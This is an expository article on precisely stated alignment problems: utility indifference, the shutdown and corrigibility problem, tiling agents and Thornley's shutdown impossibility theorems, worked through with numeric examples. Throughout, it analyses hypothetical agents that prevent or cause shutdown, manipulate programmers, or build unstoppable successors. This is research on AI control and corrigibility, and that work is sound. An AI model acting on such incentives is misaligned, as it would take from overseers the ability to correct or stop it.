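# Precisely stated alignment problems and the impossibility results they produced

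## What is a precisely stated alignment problem, and what does an impossibility theorem prove?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial agents pursue what their designers intend. Much of it deals with existing AI systems, and a smaller part is mathematical. Between 2010 and 2015, a few researchers, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, turned worries about advanced AI into problems small enough to work on with pencil and paper. They mostly found constructions that failed and, later, some theorems that rule out whole classes of solutions.

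One worry is that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it will not reach the goal once it is off. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. This adds only a small difficulty for a very capable AI, because it can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

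### Utility and the off-switch

The mathematical versions of this worry rely on two ideas from decision theory. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Here, "prefers" describes how the agent chooses, not how it feels. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

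Suppose a program runs a parcel depot for one day, and its utility is the number of parcels it sorts. It sorts 100 if nobody stops it, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its operators will press a button that stops it before it sorts any. If the program leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. It can also cut the wire to the button, which takes as long as sorting five parcels, and then it sorts 95 for certain. An expected-utility maximiser cuts the wire, even though its utility function counts only parcels and assigns no value to survival. It would do so as long as cutting the wire took less time than sorting 20 parcels.

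The program only compares averages, so doubling every number and adding seven wouldn't change its choices. But its choices do depend heavily on what the function rewards and penalizes. If the function subtracted 30 for a cut wire, cutting would yield 65 and the program would leave the button alone.

Researchers often assume expected-utility maximisation because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which the essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* explains for non-specialists. Their axioms require, among other things, that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences are not circular. Any agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function, whether or not its code contains one. The theorem does not show that a given machine satisfies the axioms.

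### From a worry to a problem

The depot example covers one agent on one day. A general claim has to specify a class of agents, since a thermostat also switches off without resisting. It also has to specify a class of environments, because an agent that cannot reach the wire or influence the operators has no way to interfere. Finally, it needs a list of conditions for a good design, which must include one about usefulness because a program that does nothing never resists shutdown.

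Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) specified the agents, environment and conditions in *Corrigibility*. The agents maximise expected utility and assign a probability to every observation after every action. The environment has three steps: the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The conditions are five desiderata for the utility function, including that it must give the agent no incentive to prevent or cause the button press. They framed this condition in terms of incentives because they distrusted penalties like the 30 points for a cut wire. If an agent has a reason to deceive its programmers, penalising "deception" gives it a reason to look for some trick that the definition of deception misses.

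Other papers define the shutdown problem differently. *Human Control* (2023) uses a causal diagram in which the AI's first decision can affect a human, the human's response can affect the AI's second decision, and that second decision affects whether the system and any subagents really shut down. A design solves the problem if expected human utility is not negative, so an agent that sometimes disobeyed could in principle pass. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, since a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage one. It also limits the requirement to circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A theorem about one of these versions can't be applied to the others until someone shows that its premises hold for them too.

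### The three problems

In 2010, Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which adds a compensating term to the utility function so that the agent expects equal utility whether or not anyone presses the button. In the depot example, the agent would receive a credit of 100 for a day when it was stopped, equal to the value of the working day it lost, so cutting the wire would only waste time.

Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015 as a small model of corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its developers' attempts to correct, change or stop it. Thornley stated the problem compactly in *The shutdown problem* (2024). The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should neither prevent nor cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

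Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Marcello Herreshoff set out the tiling-agents problem in 2013. An agent can build a successor, which can build another, and the problem is to find a decision procedure that approves successors with the same procedure. An agent that relies on formal proof faces the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, it cannot prove that its own theory is trustworthy, so it cannot approve a successor that uses the same theory.

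Researchers in a field without agreed methods have trouble telling good ideas from bad ones. A shared problem with explicit conditions lets them compare their attempts and gives newcomers a place to start. In an email that Soares (2016) reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Yudkowsky attributed most of the benefit to stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are open.

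### Four kinds of negative result

The weakest kind of negative result is a counterexample to a single construction. Soares and colleagues tried a utility function built on Armstrong's idea in a setting where a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. The agent did best by building a small arm to press its own button whenever the coin came up tails. This shows that the formula they tested fails, but another might work. In their 2015 paper, they say only that there may be no simple combination of the same form that would. Each of the paper's six numbered theorems describes how agents with a particular form of utility function behave, and none rules out a solution.

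A theorem that certain conditions conflict is more general, because it covers every object in a class, including those nobody has thought of yet. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on voting is the standard example. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of voters' rankings into one consistent collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ordering each pair of options only by how voters rank that pair, and giving no single voter the power to dictate the result. Thornley has proved theorems of this type about shutdown. In Thorstad's restatement of one, an agent that meets six conditions on preference and planning, and can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, reliably chooses to prevent the press if it prefers what it predicts will happen without one.

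In results from computability theory, the obstacle is instead recognising a good design. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists as a corollary that nobody can always detect in advance that a superintelligent system intends harm. Many harmless programs may still exist, and the theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is harmless or building only programs of a type that a checker can handle.

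Some problems are open, meaning that nobody has solved them or proved them impossible to solve. Soares and colleagues described the shutdown problem as wide open in 2015 because no proposal had met all their desiderata. Years of failed attempts are some evidence that a problem is hard, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many people tried and how many approaches they covered, and in 2015 few people had tried to solve the shutdown problem.

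These categories are easily confused, even in the specialist literature. Brcic and Yampolskiy's table of impossibility theorems lists "uninterruptibility", the claim that under certain conditions nobody can turn off an intelligent agent, alongside the theorems of Gödel, Arrow and Rice. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark this claim as unproven, with results only under limited assumptions. They also warn that some theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

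### Premises as exits

A conflict theorem about agents typically has this form: for every agent in class *A* there is an environment in class *E* in which the agent violates at least one of the conditions *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ. Designers who want an agent that always meets all the conditions must therefore build one outside *A* or ensure that it never faces some of the environments in *E*. The proof needs only one bad environment for each agent, so how often real systems would encounter such environments is an empirical question.

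Arrow's theorem has long been used this way. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis that treats impossibility results as design specifications, describes it as a map of the trade-offs among voting conditions and considers which condition to relax a research question of its own. For example, a voting rule can rank candidates by total points, with each ballot giving no points to the last-placed candidate, one to the next, two to the next and so on. This rule violates only the condition about pairs, because a voter can reverse the collective order of two candidates by moving a third up or down.

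Thornley recommends that designers use the shutdown theorems in the same way, to guide the search for a solution. One of his six premises is that the agent is indifferent between courses of events that differ only in its actions towards the button. Thorstad observes that some natural responses deny this premise by making the agent care about the tampering itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists its ways of avoiding the impossibility results in its title. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options neither ranked nor equally good, and non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outweigh any amount of another. The paper also changes the environment so that the machine may defer to another party, instead of blocking or causing a shutdown as in standard versions.

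Avoiding an impossibility result does not by itself produce a working design. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recall in *Understanding Trust* that Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. This was a way around the tiling difficulty, but Armstrong gave no positive result for such agents. Demski and colleagues offered sketches of positive results twelve years later.

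Some ways of avoiding an impossibility result also sacrifice more than others. Dropping the condition that the agent be competent solves the shutdown problem immediately, but nobody would build the resulting agent. *The Deterministic Horizon* acknowledges that its constructive view would be weaker if some theorem's only engineering lesson were to avoid the problem entirely. It reports no such case in the four domains it covers and makes no claim about others.

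### Two readings of the theorems

Researchers disagree about how much these theorems reveal about alignment. Brcic and Yampolskiy want safety research to start from the limits of what any AI could do and work towards current technology, using impossibility theorems as guides. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) supports theoretical work because generally capable systems do not exist yet and so cannot be tested, and few guarantees about them have been proven. On this view, a conflict theorem helps researchers understand how difficult alignment is, avoid attempts that cannot succeed, and identify from its premises which features of an agent cause the conflict.

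Thorstad is more sceptical, though he doesn't challenge most of Thornley's premises. He questions whether arguments and theorems about shutdown show that people would struggle to stop an AI before it caused an existential catastrophe. He argues that this conclusion needs substantial further assumptions about what the agent values. A catastrophe would set back many goals, and an agent that gives enough weight to human welfare may have no reason to resist a shutdown that prevents one.

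A more basic objection is that the difficulty may come from the model and disappear in a better one. In 2016, a reviewer assessing MIRI's papers for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, expected real agents to reason by heuristics and use logic only where it helped, and doubted that a problem in the foundations of logic was very relevant to them. Soares replied that heuristics which approximate an unworkable method will probably not work well either.

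The 2015 paper partly supports both readings. Soares and colleagues thought it quite likely that the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning would look nothing like theirs. They also expected it to be difficult, in any framework, to remove an agent's incentive to deceive or manipulate programmers whose goals differ from its own.

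## What did the original shutdown problem show?

In his 2010 report, Armstrong kept the guard with a finger on the detonator and changed the AI's utility function so that an explosion had the same utility as a successful defection.

*AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum version of the idea, gives failure rates for the AI's two options. An AI that is going to defect can take control of the guard first or leave the guard alone. Taking control is an extra step that can go wrong, so that plan fails 2 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to the explosives, while the simpler plan fails 1 per cent of the time. An ordinary AI still takes control of the guard first, because the simpler plan ends in an explosion. An AI that rates an explosion as highly as success compares only the two failure rates, so it defects without taking control of the guard, and the guard blows it up.

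If the designers knew which outcomes counted as defection, they could simply give those outcomes a terrible utility. Armstrong wanted a method for a utility function too complicated for anyone to follow. He made the explosives depend on a random event *X*, such as a quantum measurement, which sets them off if it returns 1 and does nothing if it returns 0. The designers make a 1 almost certain. They then group the AI's possible futures by their history up to the measurement. Each group *E* contains some futures in which *X* = 1, called E₁, and some in which *X* = 0, called E₀. The new utility function *v* agrees with the old function *u* everywhere except in E₁, where a future ω gets

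v(ω) = u(ω) − avg(E₁) + avg(E₀).

Here avg is the average of *u* over a set of futures, weighted by probability. The subtraction cancels the utility the AI could expect from an explosion, and the addition replaces it with what the AI could expect without one. If the AI expected 0 from an explosion and 50 otherwise, it now expects 50 either way. Armstrong proved that the probability of measuring a 1 doesn't affect the decisions an AI maximising *v* makes before the measurement.

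Grouping the futures by history answers an objection from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong's first version compared all the futures in which *X* = 1 with all those in which *X* = 0. Suppose there are four equally likely futures, two with *X* = 0, worth 2 and 0, and two with *X* = 1, both worth 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the correction raises both of the *X* = 1 futures to 1 and the AI is indifferent. If the AI then learns something that leaves only the future worth 2 and one of those worth 1, it has a reason to stop the explosives from going off. When all the futures in a group share the same history, nothing the AI observes before the measurement can rule out some of them and leave the others.

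People had occasionally suggested making an AI ignore its off-button by making it believe that nobody would ever press it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, objected that "nobody will ever press it" is hard to define in basic terms, and that giving a potential superintelligence false beliefs could have dangerous side effects. Indifference instead changes the AI's values and leaves its beliefs accurate. The AI still acts as if *X* = 1 were impossible, because it values futures where *X* = 1 as though *X* had been 0.

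An indifferent AI has no reason to protect its off-switch either. It might take the switch apart if it needed the materials, so Armstrong expected designers to combine indifference with more active measures. Armstrong had listed other weaknesses in 2010. People probably couldn't sort all possible futures into the right groups, and leaving that job to the AI would be dangerous. If the AI worked out that the measurement could not give a 0, the correction would require dividing zero by zero. An AI that rewrote its own utility function might keep the correction but undermine its purpose, for instance by raising the value of defecting in futures where the measurement never takes place.

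### The three-step model

MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the paper by Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, three months before the workshop that published it. They replaced the explosives with a shutdown button. In their three-step model, the agent takes a first action, a₁, observes the button, and then takes a second action. It can foresee that some first actions make a press more likely. The agent chooses by working backwards. For every first action and observation, it finds the second action with the highest utility, and then it takes the first action with the highest average utility.

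The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is their first attempt to write down their own goals, and they do not fully trust it. U_S rewards shutting down. They have to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
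4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues did not think making the agent uncertain about its utility function would be enough. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by expressing their own dissatisfaction. The agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist a shutdown that stopped it from drugging them, because the mistake is in the rule it uses to learn what to do.

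### How much should shutdown be worth?

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. If U_S gives the agent a fixed utility *c* for shutting down and less for anything else, then U_S on its own leads to the same choices whether *c* is 1 or 1,000. The size of *c* matters in the combination because the agent compares what it can get after a press with what it can get without one.

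Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 if the button stays unpressed, and there is a 0.5 chance of a press. The agent could also distract the programmers so that they never press the button, or provoke them so that the chance of a press rises to 0.9. Either would reduce the value of its normal work to 9.

| First action | Value if the button stays unpressed | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
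|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Distract the programmers | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Provoke the programmers | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

Distracting them beats the default if 9 > 5 + 0.5*c*, so *c* must be below 8. Provoking them beats the default if 0.9 + 0.9*c* > 5 + 0.5*c*, so *c* must be above 10.25. Between 8 and 10.25, the agent does its work and leaves the button alone.

Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results. Theorem 1 applies to any action that is worse than the default for normal work but makes a press less likely. The agent prefers such an action to the default if shutdown is worth less than a threshold specific to that action. The threshold is the action's value for normal work minus a correction. The correction is the amount by which that value falls short of the default's, multiplied by the chance that the button stays unpressed under the default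 and divided by the reduction in the chance of a press. In the example, the threshold is 9 − (1 × 0.5)/0.5 = 8.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, costly actions that make a button press more likely. Here, the agent prefers the action if shutdown is worth more than 9 + (1 × 0.5)/0.4 = 10.25. This could be very dangerous, because an agent that gains from a shutdown but can't reach its own button might do something harmful to get its programmers to press it.

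The safe range depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating the programmers. If distracting or provoking them lowered its utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range would shrink to between 9.8 and 10.025, and as the loss approached zero, only 10 would remain. Soares and colleagues therefore set *c* equal to the highest utility the agent can reach with the button unpressed, which is 10 in this example.

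These results are ordinary arithmetic about expected values and have little to do with off-switches in particular. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* derives them for a gambler who has an even chance of winning $100 or $10. The gambler would accept a top prize of $90 if the chance of winning it rose to 75 per cent, because the gamble would then be worth $70 on average instead of $55.

The two theorems don't define manipulation. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent may spend extra effort making sure that a new subagent is corrigible, which may reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the shutdown button. That action fits Theorem 1 but isn't manipulative. Some manipulative actions also fit neither theorem.

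### The correction term

A fixed utility for shutdown soon stops matching the utility of normal work. The programmers may not know in advance how much utility the agent can reach, and the amount changes as it works. If shutdown and normal work are both worth 10 and the agent then wins a lottery that makes normal work worth 20, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. If normal work instead becomes worth 5, it has a reason to get the button pressed.

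Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's correction so that it changes with the agent's first action. If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N. If somebody presses it, U equals U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term is the agent's expected U_N after action a₁, given that nobody presses the button. It compensates the agent for the normal work it would lose in a shutdown, so the agent has no incentive to prevent a press. The second term is the agent's expected U_S, given that somebody does press the button. Subtracting this term removes the incentive to cause a press.

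In the example, suppose U_S gives 3 for shutting down. The default action then gets a correction of 10 − 3 = 7, so it is worth 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Provoking the programmers gets a correction of 9 − 3 = 6, so it is worth 9 either way. Distracting them is also worth 9, because no one presses the button. The agent chooses the default, and it would do the same if U_S gave 3,000 for shutting down, because the correction would then be 10 − 3,000 = −2,990.

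The programmers can calculate f even though its definition looks circular. The value of f depends on how much U_S the agent will get after a press, which depends on its second action, and the agent chooses that action by maximising a function that includes f. When it makes that choice, the first action is in the past, so f(a₁) is the same number for every remaining option. If two options are worth 3 and 1 according to U_S, adding 7 makes them worth 10 and 8, and the agent makes the same choice. The programmers can therefore predict the agent's second action after a press from U_S alone and use that prediction to calculate f.

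Theorem 3 follows immediately. After a press, the agent chooses its second action exactly as a U_S-maximiser would, so it shuts down and meets desideratum 1.

Theorem 4 is about the agent's first action, a₁. If nobody presses the button, the agent's expected utility is E[U_N | no press; a₁]. If somebody does, it is E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁). Since f(a₁) equals E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁], the U_S terms cancel and the expected utility is the same in both cases. The chance of a press therefore doesn't affect the total. The agent takes whichever first action gives the highest expected U_N given that nobody presses the button, and it won't give up any of that utility to change the chance of a press.

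Theorem 5 shows that, until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will. If nobody presses it, the agent goes on maximising U_N. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a casino game in which a player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss determines which box the player gets. Before the toss, the casino adjusts the money in the blue box to match the red one. The player should put all the money in the red box and has no reason to care how the coin lands.

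This appears to satisfy desiderata 2 and 3 as well. But Theorem 4 also leads to both failures that Soares and colleagues found.

### Successors that nobody can stop

Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and will write the software for its heavy machinery. It could make the software bring the machines to a safe halt when someone presses the shutdown button, but this would take a little extra time and lower the value of its normal work from 10 to 9.99. Suppose also that U_S gives 0 for a shutdown in which the machines stop and −1,000 for one in which they keep running.

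If the agent builds machines that stop, the correction is 9.99 − 0 = 9.99, and the plan is worth 9.99 with or without a press. If it builds machines that keep running, the correction is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010. After a press it gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10, so this plan is worth 10 either way. The agent therefore saves the extra time and builds machines that nobody can stop. Raising the penalty to a million would not change its choice, because the correction would grow by the same amount.

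Theorem 6 states the general result. If one action is even slightly better than another according to U_N, the agent takes it, no matter how much worse it is according to U_S if someone presses the button. So the agent would not accept even a slight inconvenience to keep its own shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its code, or to make sure that new subagents obey shutdown commands. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example of an AI that coordinates drones around the world and would give up none of its normal work to make sure that they could land safely before it shut down.

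Armstrong ran into the same problem when he extended indifference from shutdown to any change of values. His agent moves from one utility function to another and receives a correction that makes up the difference. He proved that it maximises only the old function before the change and only the new one after it. Such an agent will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. Armstrong called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", since indifference requires it, but he accepted that the behaviour might be undesirable.

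The two papers disagree about whether Armstrong's version has trouble with successors. Soares and colleagues write that it avoids this failure. Armstrong writes that the agent lacks motivation to preserve its value-updating machinery and might build subagents without such machinery, and he lists both among the issues that a small tweak might resolve. His account fits the mathematics better, because his correction also compensates the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. Soares and colleagues were less optimistic about a fix, since this kind of compensation seemed to them fairly central to how indifference works.

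They also saw a tension between desiderata 4 and 5. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button has to prefer a U_N of 10 to 9.99, even if the higher value comes from building machines that can't be stopped. To keep its successors stoppable, it would have to accept some loss of U_N, and it is unclear how much. Requiring it to accept any loss is a bad answer, because the agent might use up valuable resources checking again and again that it could shut down. The programmers could try to write the danger of unstoppable machines into U_N, but they don't trust U_N to be correct.

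### The coin and the arm

The second failure appears when the agent observes something besides the button. In the coin example from Soares and colleagues, U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches the toss, and the chance of a press does not depend on the coin, heads and tails are equally likely when nobody presses the button. The expected utility of watching is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

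If the agent builds the arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. By Theorem 4, the whole plan also has an expected utility of 10. After tails, the arm presses the button, and the correction raises the agent's expected utility to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates desideratum 3. It would do so even if building the arm reduced U_N by 4, because it would still expect 6.

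Theorem 4 only shows that the agent won't accept a lower expected U_N, conditional on the button not being pressed, in order to change the chance of a press. Building an arm that presses the button after bad luck raises that conditional expectation, because the cases without a press then contain only good luck. This works however unlikely the good outcome is. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a prize worth 10, arranging a press in case it loses raises the expectation from 0.00001 to 10. An agent that cannot reach its button could commit itself to destructive actions after any bad outcome, so that its programmers shut it down.

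For the same reason, the agent has an incentive to prevent some presses, which violates desideratum 2. If someone has already built an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent expects 0, because the button stays unpressed only on tails. Removing the arm raises this to 5. In a more realistic case, the programmers might plan to shut the agent down after an event that is very good news according to the flawed U_N. Soares and colleagues note that the agent would then have an incentive to modify the programmers.

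They compared this behaviour to evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action it would most like to learn it had taken. They thought counterfactual reasoning, in which the agent considers what an action would cause, might fix the problem, but left the details to future work.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this failure with a story about a slightly different one. A casino tosses a coin and puts $100 in a blue box if it lands on heads, or nothing if it lands on tails. It puts $50 in a red box to match the average. The player gets the blue box unless someone presses a button. The casino then reveals that the coin landed on tails, so the player presses the button to get the $50. The compensation was out of date once the player knew the result, which is the flaw that Bostrom had found in Armstrong's first version. Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote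 that, in longer scenarios, the correction needs separate terms for every partial history. In their own coin example, the agent builds the arm even though the correction is exactly right for each first action.

A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* raised much the same objection to Armstrong's own version. The commenter imagined learning at midnight whether anyone had tried to kill them that day, dying if someone had, and being indifferent to this news. They could hire an agent to play a lottery that evening and try to kill them if the ticket lost. In most futures without a murder attempt, they would have won the lottery, so the plan seemed worth as much as winning.

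Armstrong replied that his correction applies to one particular random event and only compares futures with the same history up to that event. By then the lottery is over, so someone who has lost it gets the utility of losing and surviving. The commenter agreed that this answered the objection.

The same answer works for the coin. In Armstrong's version, the button sends a signal along a wire, and a random event almost always lets the signal through but very occasionally blocks it. The correction makes the agent indifferent to whether the signal gets through. If the coin lands on tails and the arm presses the button, the agent gets the utility of a future in which the coin landed on tails and the signal was blocked, which is 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, and any utility lost in building it makes it worse than watching. Soares and colleagues instead applied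 the correction to the button press itself, which the agent can make depend on the coin.

Armstrong's version has a different problem. The agent acts as if the signal will never get through, although the designers have made it almost certain that it will. Soares and colleagues note that this leads to bad gambles. After a press, for example, the agent would bet everything it owned, for a small prize, that the random event will block the signal. The reply to the lottery objection also assumes that nobody can influence the event, which is why Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement.

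### What the theorems leave open

Theorems 1 and 2 cover only the combination with a fixed reward for shutdown, and Theorems 3 to 6 only the one with f. Soares and colleagues wrote only that it "seems possible" that no other simple combination of the same form works.

The tension between desiderata 4 and 5 comes closest to a general impossibility result. If desideratum 5 means that the agent must act exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button, then no formula can give it an incentive to keep its successors stoppable. But the wording of desideratum 5 includes "otherwise", which could allow the agent to secure its successors' obedience first and then maximise U_N with whatever is left. Soares and colleagues asked what the two desiderata should mean but did not settle on an answer, so they had no precise conditions to prove incompatible.

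Thornley's theorems are more general. The forum post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* also makes a more general claim, that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a condition on how it bets and a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown.

Even with a perfect way of combining the two functions, the programmers would still have to write U_S. Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers already had U_S, and called this assumption unrealistic. A program that runs on one computer and has hardly interacted with the world can save itself to disk and turn off the power. But an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately let go of its heavy machinery. If it had to take down everything it had built, parts of the agent would need to keep running for hours or days.

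Soares and colleagues used the shutdown button as a toy model because shutdown is a crude form of correction that raises many of the same difficulties as other kinds. They did not expect anyone to attach such a button to a real agent. Their definition of corrigibility also requires, for example, that an agent not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and that it tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. They expected another framework to replace theirs and thought it might even abandon utility maximisation, though they did not yet know what could be used instead.

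## Which assumptions make an agent resist shutdown?

The 2015 paper analysed particular utility functions. Thornley instead started from general conditions on an agent's preferences and worked out what any agent that meets them will do about its shutdown button. None of his three theorems, published online in 2024, assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

The theorems concern agents that know about the button and can do something about it, unlike DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero.

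### Leave, Prevent or Cause

At each time step in Thornley's model, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. A full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The agent is usually unsure which trajectory will follow, so each action gives it a lottery, meaning a set of possible trajectories with the agent's own estimate of the probability of each.

An agent may prefer one of two lotteries, be indifferent between them, or have a preferential gap, where it neither ranks them nor treats them as equally good. For example, someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds $10 to the salary, while someone with a preferential gap may still have no preference after the raise.

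In what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, the agent has three options:

- **Leave**: the agent leaves the button alone, and the probability of a press is *g*.
- **Prevent**: the agent tries to stop a press, which lowers the probability to *f*.
- **Cause**: the agent tries to bring about a press, which raises the probability to *h*.

If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once, and otherwise it keeps running. The three options affect only the probability of a press, not how good either future will be, so tampering carries no penalty.

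Suppose the parcel-sorting program from the first section is in such a state, with *g* = 0.2, *f* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.9. A full day's work is worth 100. The expected utility of each option depends on how much utility the program gets for a day when it is stopped:

| Value of a stopped day | Leave | Prevent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 95 | 10 |
| 99 | 99.8 | 99.95 | 99.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
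| 130 | 106 | 101.5 | 127 |

The program chooses Prevent if a stopped day is worth 99 and Cause if it is worth 130. It has no reason to tamper only if a stopped day is worth exactly 100. In the 2015 example, distracting or provoking the programmers reduced the agent's utility, so there was a range of safe values for shutdown. If tampering doesn't reduce utility, only one value is safe.

### The First Theorem

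The First Theorem extends this result to agents that may not calculate averages at all. If an agent prefers what it predicts will happen without a press to what it predicts will happen after one, it reliably chooses Prevent. If its preference runs the other way, it reliably chooses Cause. The theorem has six conditions:

1. *Option Set Independence.* The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
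2. *Backward Induction.* The agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step in each possible case, and uses those predictions to evaluate its present actions.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states. It may still care whether anyone presses the button.
4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* If the agent is indifferent between two prizes, it doesn't mind when some of the probability of one moves to the other.
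5. *Transitivity.* If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
6. *Better Chances.* The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

The proof first shows that the agent is choosing between different chances of the same two outcomes, a press and no press. The futures that follow a press differ only in whether the agent earlier chose Leave, Prevent or Cause, and by conditions 3 and 4 the agent is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent between the three futures without a press. By Transitivity, an agent that prefers no press to a press after one of the three actions has the same preference after the other two.

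Backward Induction then lets the agent treat each action as a gamble between a future without a press, U, and a future with one, P. Prevent gives U a probability of 1 − *f*, higher than under Leave or Cause. If the agent prefers U to P, Better Chances implies that it prefers Prevent to both alternatives. Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an action when it strictly prefers another one, so this one chooses Prevent. If the agent instead prefers P to U, it chooses Cause by the same argument.

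The argument needs Better Chances to require a strict preference for a higher chance of the better lottery. Thorstad's version requires only that a higher chance be at least as good as a lower one. An agent could meet this weaker condition, treat all three options as equally good and never tamper.

The theorem allows preferential gaps, but it doesn't determine what the agent does if it has no preference between U and P. An agent that is indifferent between them is also indifferent between Leave, Prevent and Cause, and the six conditions don't require it to choose Leave.

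### The Second Theorem

The First Theorem's conclusion would not apply to an agent with no preference about being shut down. The Second Theorem shows that such an agent could not have many other preferences if it satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. The First Theorem also assumes Option Set Independence and Transitivity. Completeness rules out preferential gaps.

Suppose an agent that meets these conditions has no preference between lotteries X and Y. Then for any lottery Z, if it prefers Z to X, it also prefers Z to Y, and if it prefers X to Z, it also prefers Y to Z. The same holds with X and Y swapped. This follows because Completeness implies that the agent is indifferent between X and Y. By Transitivity, if it prefers Z to X, it must then prefer Z to Y.

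Thornley applies this to an agent that discovers facts. Its trajectory can be short or long, and it can discover zero to five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with two, it must prefer a long one with three, four or five facts to the short one, and the short one to a long one with one or none. It can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory, the agent can lack a preference in at most six, so it prefers either the short or the long trajectory in at least 30.

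Together with the First Theorem, this means that an agent in a shutdown-influencing state will tamper with the button whenever it chooses between the two trajectories in one of those pairs. Thornley concludes that agents discriminating enough to be useful will "often" try to prevent or cause a button press. The theorem doesn't establish how often, since it covers possible pairs and not the situations an agent will meet. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if an agent that ranks many outcomes kept facing the few pairs where it is indifferent.

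### The Third Theorem

In practice, tampering with the shutdown button takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goals. Thornley calls this a resource-preserving reason to leave the button alone. The First Theorem assumes the agent has no such reasons, and the Third concerns how much an agent would give up to control the button.

The Third Theorem represents a trajectory as a list of numbers, each measuring how far the agent achieves its goals at one step. For the fact-finding agent, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means it discovers six facts, then two, and then shuts down because someone presses the button at the third step. The theorem keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. It adds Pareto Indifference, under which the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same numbers and shutdown time.

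The remaining condition is patience. A patient agent sometimes accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, and sometimes turns down a gain now because it would lose too much later. An agent without even minimal patience would always maximise what it achieves at the next step. Each action takes one step, so it could hardly carry out a plan.

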